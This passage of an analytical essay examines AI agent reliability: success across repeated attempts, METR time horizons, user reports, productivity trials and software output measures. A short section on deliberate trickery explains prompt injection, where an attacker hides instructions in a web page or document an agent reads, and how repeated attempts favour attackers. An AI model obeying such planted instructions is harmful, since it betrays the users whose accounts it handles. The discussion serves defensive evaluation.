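Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on more than three times as many tasks. A company that wants an unattended agent would do better with Astra, once it has found out which tasks Astra can handle. A user who can check each result and try again would do better with Kimi-K3, which solved 94% of the tasks at least once. Astra's average is also lower than that of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, although Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on nearly twice as many tasks. Anyone who followed only the average would have concluded that OpenAI's models had got worse at this work.

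Averages hide inconsistency in other kinds of work too. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models fill in 45 audit spreadsheets eight times each. The best model passed 69% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. In coding, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores were only between a third and a half as high when models had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

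### The rule of thirds

METR has a rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% horizon, which Wiblin reports. The model always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at a third and never succeeds at the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is:

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5⁵ + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 34%

If every task were an independent coin toss, the chance would be 0.5⁵, or 3%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the other results are very different:

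| | Rule of thirds | Every task a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Success in all of five attempts | 34% | 3% |
| Success in at least one of five attempts | 66% | 97% |

Retries almost eliminate failure in the coin-toss case, because each attempt is a fresh chance. Under the rule of thirds, they help only with the middle group, the tasks the system sometimes solves, and make no difference to the third it never solves. Wiblin concludes that a company can't remove people entirely from a set of tasks when AI never manages a third of it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, includes a category of tasks like this. In that category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the same failures recurred.

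Even for the middle group, retries help only if somebody can recognise a success and undo a failure. A programmer can do both by running the tests and discarding bad code, but a company that has refunded the wrong customer can't fix the mistake just by trying again.

METR's public data support the idea that successes cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at each model's set of repeated attempts at each task. In 83% of these sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the outcome depended only on the model and the length of the task.

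But the proportions vary between models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Astra always solved 46% of tasks, sometimes solved 25% and never solved 29%, which is fairly close to thirds. Kimi-K3 sometimes solved 80%, much closer to the coin-toss case. An outsider who knows only a model's average or its 50% horizon can't tell which pattern it follows.

A few attempts also can't establish that a model "always" or "never" succeeds at a task. A model with a 90% chance of success has a 53% chance of passing all six of METR's usual attempts, and a model with a 10% chance of success is equally likely to fail all six. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a task with no observed success may still have a success probability above zero. Other tasks may be impossible because the test itself is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline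 tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### Rewordings and similar tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files. They ran each task five times as written and with five rewordings that kept the meaning. They also gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data, and asked the models how confident they were.

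Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. The newest models were modestly better at handling reworded requests. They were also better calibrated, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. Users need that difference to decide which results to check.

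Overall, the group found only small gains in reliability over 24 months, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This seems to count against fast progress, but part of the result comes from the definition of consistency. For each task with success rate p, the score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is either 100% or 0%, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. An old model that always solves 20% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 1. A new model that always solves 70% and solves the others half the time would score only 0.7, although it does everything the old one did and much more. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose measures like this to separate reliability from ability. For judging whether AI can take over work, the share of tasks that it solves every time is more useful, and that share can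 rise while their score stays the same. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover Opus 5 or Astra.

They argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, even if a good enough model would also be reliable. A model that never fails is consistent, but current models are far from that point. Until they reach it, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the figures for Astra and Kimi-K3 show.

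A model can also do well at one kind of task and badly at another that looks similar to a person. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks, although both involve finding a record, applying the company's policy and updating the database. Opus 5 was more consistent across the two, with 81% in retail and 66% in car insurance, but it succeeded in only 50% of attempts at travel bookings. A company that tried Opus 4.6 on shop refunds could not have told from the results how badly it would handle insurance claims.

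### Deliberate trickery

Newman listed resistance to tricks among his signs of fast progress, and in his slow scenario agents keep falling for scams. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. An agent's average performance on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks, because an attacker looks for the one request that works. A common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

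Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If a trick works 1% of the time and the attacker can try it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A 99% success rate is therefore far too low for an agent guarding a bank account, though it would be excellent for one drafting letters. An agent under attack has to resist every attempt, so the relevant measure is how often it resists all of them.

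A test with a fixed list of known tricks is weak evidence, because a developer can train a model to resist that list. A test is much more informative if skilled attackers can study the system and change their methods as they go. If their success rate fell steadily from one generation of models to the next, that would be good evidence against Newman's slow scenario. The comparison should include human employees facing the same attackers, since people fall for scams too.

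### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR also reports a model's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's older suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, almost 11 times shorter.

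The logistic curve that METR fits makes it possible to extend this to 95%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

steepness = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) ≈ 0.405 per doubling of task length

doublings between the 50% and 95% horizons = ln 19 / 0.405 ≈ 7.3

95% horizon = 289 / 2^7.3 ≈ 2 minutes

Taken literally, METR's curve implies that a model completing half of the tasks that take a person most of a working day is dependable only on tasks of about two minutes. But this result depends on the shape of the curve far from the middle, where METR has the least evidence. Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates such as 95%.

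Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a different curve, which gives very different horizons. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 95% horizon is about a fourteenth. For Opus 4.5, these would be 93 minutes and 21 minutes. The measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes doesn't fit Ord's curve, but no measurement shows that the logistic curve is right at 95% either.

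The uncertainty is greater because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Both the 27-minute and the 2-minute figures for Opus 4.5 fall in this range. If difficulty hardly changes there, a slight improvement in a model or a slight change in the data could raise the model's 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

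Flawed tasks could also exaggerate the gap. If 10% (an invented figure) of tasks of every length were impossible, an observed success rate of 80% would mean 89% on the sound tasks, and 50% would mean 56%. A logistic curve through the corrected points has a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, a third longer than before, and a 95% horizon of 9 minutes, almost five times as long as before. If about 15% of tasks were impossible, a true fourfold gap would look like the nearly 11-fold gap METR measured.

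That many impossible tasks would be surprising here, though it has happened in other tests. For 71% of the tasks in METR's enlarged suite, the human time comes from people whose solutions passed the automatic marking, so those tasks are possible. The marking could still reject some good solutions. Flawed tasks probably explain at most part of the gap, but even a small share of them makes the two-minute figure unreliable.

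An 80% horizon doesn't measure consistency on a single task. A model that always solves four-fifths of the half-hour tasks and never solves the others has an 80% success rate at that length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated attempts by Merlet Echavarría. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For a typical model, it would have been about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore seems to come from differences between tasks, rather than from models that succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

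The 80% horizon has been growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days respectively. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecasts that requiring 80% success would delay the arrival of month-long tasks by only a few months on the recent trend, or by about a year on the long-run one. Opus 4.5 has a wider gap between its two horizons, which suggests a longer delay. The gap is 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if each doubling takes four months and two years if each takes seven. Starting from the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about September 2028 at the faster pace and in late 2030 at the slower one. Reaching that level on real research work may take longer still, if Naam is right about the 80% horizon inside OpenAI.

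### Whether reliability needs a new method

In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Two months earlier, according to Wiblin, a common view in the industry was that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually from experience or had some other major design improvement. Wiblin could see no progress on these supposed obstacles. He thinks more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had reduced the chance of a mistake at each step until delegation became worthwhile.

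Simple arithmetic shows how a gradual improvement could have such a sudden effect. If a task has n steps, any mistake is fatal and the chance of a mistake at each step is e, then:

success on the whole task = (1 − e)^n

| Chance of a mistake per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
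| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

If the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.5%, a user would hardly notice the difference on any one step, but success on the 100-step task rises from 13% to 61%, enough to turn a nuisance into a useful tool. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can complete at any given success rate. A hundredfold gain in reliability is 6.6 halvings, which would take a little over two years if task length keeps doubling every four months. So the need for a hundredfold gain is not in itself a reason to expect slow progress.

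The formula leaves out recovery from mistakes, which matters a lot in practice. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at changing course after an error, but still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Clear feedback was available in the Bun port but not at Mona's café.

The formula also assumes the risk is the same at every step. In 2026 Ord concluded from METR's curves that the risk falls as a task goes on, which would make very long tasks easier than the table suggests. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish that the risk falls. If some tasks are much harder than others, the hard ones cause most of the early failures and the easier ones remain, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave some evidence against a falling risk for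 five leading models in METR's older data, but the result for the newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for Zhao's preprint, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. A better experiment would cut the same task to several lengths and run each version many times.

Existing training methods can improve some kinds of reliability. When a model sometimes succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning can reinforce the successful attempts. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on their own tasks and raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Tasks that a model never solves are harder to improve this way, because there are no successes to learn from. Making fewer random slips won't help either if one necessary step always fails, for example because the agent can't remember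 what it learned last week. The case for a new method is strongest for tasks like these.

The arrival of usable coding agents is good evidence that some dependable work did not have to wait for such a method. It is weaker evidence for the fast scenario, because software gives models unusually good feedback and companies had put great effort into training for it. Messy tasks that earlier models always failed would be a better test. If new models began to solve them consistently without any change of method, the case for scaling would be much stronger. If averages rose only because models succeeded more often at tasks they could already sometimes do, there would still be a serious possibility that a new method is needed.

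## Weighing what users say

Researchers choose the tasks in a test, tidy them and decide how to score them, while users bring whatever they need done, with its missing context and private preferences. User reports can reveal failures that no benchmark contains and uses that no test designer thought of. They also show whether a system is worth the trouble of instructing and correcting it, which scores don't measure.

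The users who report their experiences are a biased sample, though. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers found that 92% of daily AI users considered themselves more productive than their peers. Anyone who found AI useless would have stopped using it daily and dropped out of that group. Striking anecdotes are even less representative. If 100,000 people each try something ambitious and the system succeeds 1% of the time, there will be 1,000 true success stories, enough to fill a news feed for weeks.

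Users tend to overrate a new model at first because they start with things the last model couldn't do and discover the new one's own faults later. Marketing can raise their expectations so high that a good product disappoints them. With practice, users also learn which tasks to hand over, and they may credit the model with their own improvement. 80,000 Hours suggests that some people who call AI useless gave up on it early and are describing systems that companies have since replaced.

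### Three receptions

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI the same day. Others complained that it made things up. OpenAI's tests partly supported both views. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59% to 47%) but also invented facts about twice as often (33% to 16%). It did both because it made more claims overall. Epoch published its disappointing FrontierMath result at about the same time.

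As 2025 went on, users complained mainly that reasoning models had become much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his own forecast, because he had hoped that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks. These mixed reports described o3 fairly well, and users noticed that its gains were narrow when few benchmarks could measure this. By Newman's criteria, the reports were a sign of slow progress.

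GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Wiblin called it "bang on the existing capabilities trend", but the public regarded it as a flop, and a popular media story was that AI progress had more or less stopped. Newman had drafted *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* before the launch and found almost nothing to change afterwards, which he took as a sign of how uneventful the model was. Many users complained that a new feature, which selected whether GPT-5 would think at length about a question, often selected wrongly. Users who got a hasty answer might have blamed the model's intelligence for a fault in how the product used it.

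The measurements showed that progress had not halted. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 137 minutes, compared with 94 for o3. That is a little over half a doubling in 113 days. At that rate the horizon doubles every 208 days, which is close to the long-run pace but slower than the trend since 2024. On the ECI, GPT-5 fell in the middle of the faster recent trend. Users were right that the step from o3 was modest, but they were comparing models released less than four months apart. At 15 ECI points a year, a company that releases a model every four months gains 5 points each time, while one that waits two years gains 30. The name GPT-5 led people to expect the larger step, and many misread its absence as a slowdown.

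The mood reversed after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In October Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had called AI agents slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the change in his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Other programmers posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

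METR's figures again look much calmer. Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon on the original suite and about one and a half times its horizon on the newer one, after 109 days. Both are within the range of trends that METR had already found. A steady gain can still change users' behaviour suddenly, because people delegate a task only when doing so saves time. If instructing the system and checking its work take time c, the task takes a person time T, and the person redoes every failure, delegation pays when:

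chance of success > c / T

If a two-hour task needs 50 minutes of instruction and checking, a model has to succeed about 42% of the time to break even. A model that succeeds 35% of the time wastes 8 minutes per task on average, while one that succeeds half the time saves 10. Thousands of programmers with similar tasks could start saving time in the same month and all report a dramatic improvement, even if the model had improved no faster than its predecessors.

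The December reports therefore seem to have been right about usefulness, well before any controlled trial could confirm it. They were a poorer guide to the rate of progress and gave little evidence about other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours argued that the gains came from training specifically on this kind of autonomous task. Karpathy's second statement is about programming, so it doesn't show that he expected agents to master every other job sooner. Still, it deserves more weight than an enthusiast's praise, because he had publicly taken the opposite view two months earlier.

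### Measured and felt speed

A user who says that AI saves time is relying on an estimate of how long the same task would have taken without it. METR made this comparison properly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

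Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they wanted, or none, though most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported their times. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each on average.

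| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, forecast | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 48. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and were otherwise reasonable judges of their work, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the real times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

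Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to write instructions, wait, and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

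The most serious objection is that this was an unusually hard setting for AI. Someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained a lot from the same tools. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this, and METR (2025) later said it worried that people would take the result to mean AI tools were generally useless. Another objection is that the developers lacked practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. AI can also help in ways other than saving time. Some developers found the work less tiring with it, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that no single measure of productivity is the right one, and that the trial could not fully explain why perception and reality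 differed.

The trial had 16 developers, so the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speed-up they believed they had. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for programmers in general, especially with the models of late 2026, but good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

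### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly differs from no effect.

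METR considers both figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not take part at all, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

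Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only 70 tasks, and the measured saving falls to 7%.

Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that some posts nevertheless said METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but doesn't know by how much. The refusals are evidence that developers valued the tools highly, but they don't prove that the tools made developers faster, since the developers in the first trial also liked tools that slowed them down.

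METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks that suit AI, but the result would no longer describe their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI always or never would prevent selection by task, but the developers keenest on AI would be even less willing to join. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep them but would cost more.

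### More work is not always more valuable work

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the answers depend on the question. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value. The median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how the value question was worded.

How much AI speeds up people's work can differ from how much it increases the work's value, because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might work 40 hours a week, spending 30 on her main project without AI and 10 using AI to make charts and dashboards that would have taken 50 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that AI has doubled her speed. But if the charts and dashboards are worth no more than another 10 hours on the project would have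 been, the value of her work hasn't increased.

These answers probably exaggerate the gains too. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the participants regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have been overcorrecting.

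Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. This is a reason to doubt memories of past gains, though not a contradiction, because the groups were different. Respondents forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether they later report the gains they predicted.

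Usage records avoid some errors of memory. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed for each task. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff had spent suggested that AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, and they can't show whether anyone would have done those tasks by hand.

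### What laboratory staff say

Employees of AI companies use models the public can't, so their reports could be the earliest sign of acceleration, but many will have a financial interest in their employer's success. An Anthropic document quoted by the LessWrong user wunan gave a median self-reported gain of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3. A few very high answers must have pulled the mean up. wunan did not believe the figures, citing METR's trial.

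A later poll of Anthropic staff put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos at 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define this gain precisely or leave such surveys out of its reports, and would prefer an outside organisation to question the staff. The polls were also small. By METR's count, the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 polls had fewer than 20 participants each, and the Mythos poll had 130.

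Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue for caution about its models' abilities. Its February 2026 risk report cited one as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey gave it little support, because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no", so the survey may have understated the model's abilities, just as other surveys can overstate them.

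The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet METR had estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR regarded the staff figures as very weak evidence, since people had answered informal polls with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

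Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true. If AI made 55% of the work behind model progress 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, perhaps because it had to wait for computing power, the overall pace would double. But nobody outside knows the real share, and the twofold estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication also had several plausible interpretations.

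Counts of finished work don't depend on anyone's feelings, but they also need interpretation. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

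Outsiders should therefore give little weight to the multiplier itself. A change over time is somewhat more useful if the same people answer the same question, though their enthusiasm may grow as the models improve. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who can compare many employees.

### Votes from the public

Votes on the Arena website, formerly LMArena, are user reports collected in a way that is closer to an experiment. Voters don't know which model wrote each answer, so a famous name or launch publicity can't influence them, and the site counts disappointing answers as well as impressive ones. However, most people vote right after reading, so they may reward confidence or politeness, and they rarely find out whether the advice worked.

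Developers can also choose models likely to do well in the vote. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 launch. The paper objected that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best result, and that these companies also received far more of the site's data, which they could use to train models to please its voters.

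Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 equally good variants each have a random error of 10 rating points, the top scorer will be rated about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes under the chess rating formula, but the top models are often closer together than that.

The organisers disputed several of the paper's figures. They said that any developer could submit models for testing, so a company that submitted more than its rivals was not being unfairly favoured. They also said that Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they tightened the rules. Private testing is reasonable for product design, because a developer ought to find out which version people prefer, but equal permission to test doesn't help a small laboratory that can afford only one variant. New votes on the released model would gradually remove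 the effect of luck from its score, but not the effect of training on voters' tastes. Arena ratings are therefore fairly good evidence of what people like in a short exchange and much weaker evidence of ability at long or difficult work.

### Grading a report

Five questions help to decide how much a user's report should count.

1. **Did the person choose the task in advance?** Becker and colleagues' developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Someone who posts a game that Claude built has usually picked it after seeing the result. If nobody can say how the task was chosen, treat the report as proof that the system can do such a thing at least once.
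2. **Is there a record of failures?** "It fixed 14 of the 20 bugs on my list" is far more useful than "it fixed a bug that had defeated me for a week". The same applies to complaints. A screenshot of a foolish mistake needs a count of the attempts that went well.
3. **Would the person have done the work anyway?** If so, ask how long similar work took before, preferably from records. If not, the AI has made something new possible, but the hours it would have taken by hand are not hours saved.
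4. **Did the person keep using the tool?** Look for a second report after two or three months, once the novelty has gone and the hidden faults have had time to appear. Continued use shows that the person finds it worthwhile, which may be because it makes the work easier or more pleasant rather than faster. Check as well that they used a current model, and find out which older one they are comparing it with.
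5. **Do people outside the early adopters say the same?** A thousand programmers who read one another's posts are not a thousand independent witnesses. An accountant or a nurse who uses the tool because an employer supplied it, has no audience and reports a similar gain adds more than another hundred programmers would.

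## Measuring output, adoption and spending

A programmer may be right that AI has tripled her coding speed, but her employer's customers notice only whether the finished software is better. Researchers can count output at several points between the code and the customer, and so far the gain has been smaller at each successive point.

The simplest reason is that the parts of a job AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get (Amdahl's law). In Newman's example, speeding up half the work tenfold made the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

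### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The tools they studied range from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, through agents that edit code alongside the developer, to agents that work alone until they finish a task. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

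| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A company that advertised the first row and a sceptic who quoted the last could be describing the same developers.

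Some developers probably adopt a tool just as they start a big project, so their output may rise after adoption for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users use AI privately. However, their estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials of autocomplete, with 4,867 developers in total, and found that it raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 36% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete is roughly consistent with this, but the trials can't confirm the much larger estimates for agents.

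If AI were also taking over the later stages of the work, the rise in releases should get closer to the rise in commits with each generation of tools. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, more than a quarter as much. With all three tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, a sixth as much. This is modest evidence for the slow scenario, though the newest agents had not been in use for long.

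Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that one is useless without a fixed amount of the other, like left and right shoes. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is:

output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is what AI produces, H is the human effort spent checking and finishing it, and both start at 1. If A rises tenfold and H stays the same, output rises only 1.26-fold. If the result must then pass through a second stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks to 1.10-fold. These gains are smaller than Newman's 1.8 because human effort is fixed here, whereas under Amdahl's law a worker can spend the hours saved on the rest of the job. Another tenfold rise in A would add almost nothing, but doubling H would double output. Output could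 also jump if AI became able to do the checking itself, so the 30% may not grow smoothly.

The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. More of the new apps also fail to find even a modest audience. They may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. These trends are harder to attribute to AI, because there is no similar marketplace without AI for comparison. The evidence also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

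### A company that set out to double its output

Some teams claim far larger gains. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) relays reports of programmers achieving more every week, with no apparent limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with a more modest aim. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

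Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase, since the target put pressure on everyone. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI use at April 2026 levels raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, and may have used it more when they had more work to do. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though both tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

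The effect seemed to grow, from about 12% more output when a developer first used AI to a doubling of output after nine months. Practice or better models could explain this, since Anthropic released three models during the study. To separate the two, He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each release. They also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found a jump just as large. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better models.

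A target can lead people to meet it only on paper, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues had no measure of the additional code's value.

Reviewers became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. The company thus kept its pace partly by having people review less. Developers did not have to undo their changes more often, but missed faults can cause trouble too late to show up in that measure. Other organisations may not have cut back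 on human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The typical rate for those with traceable AI use was 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them.

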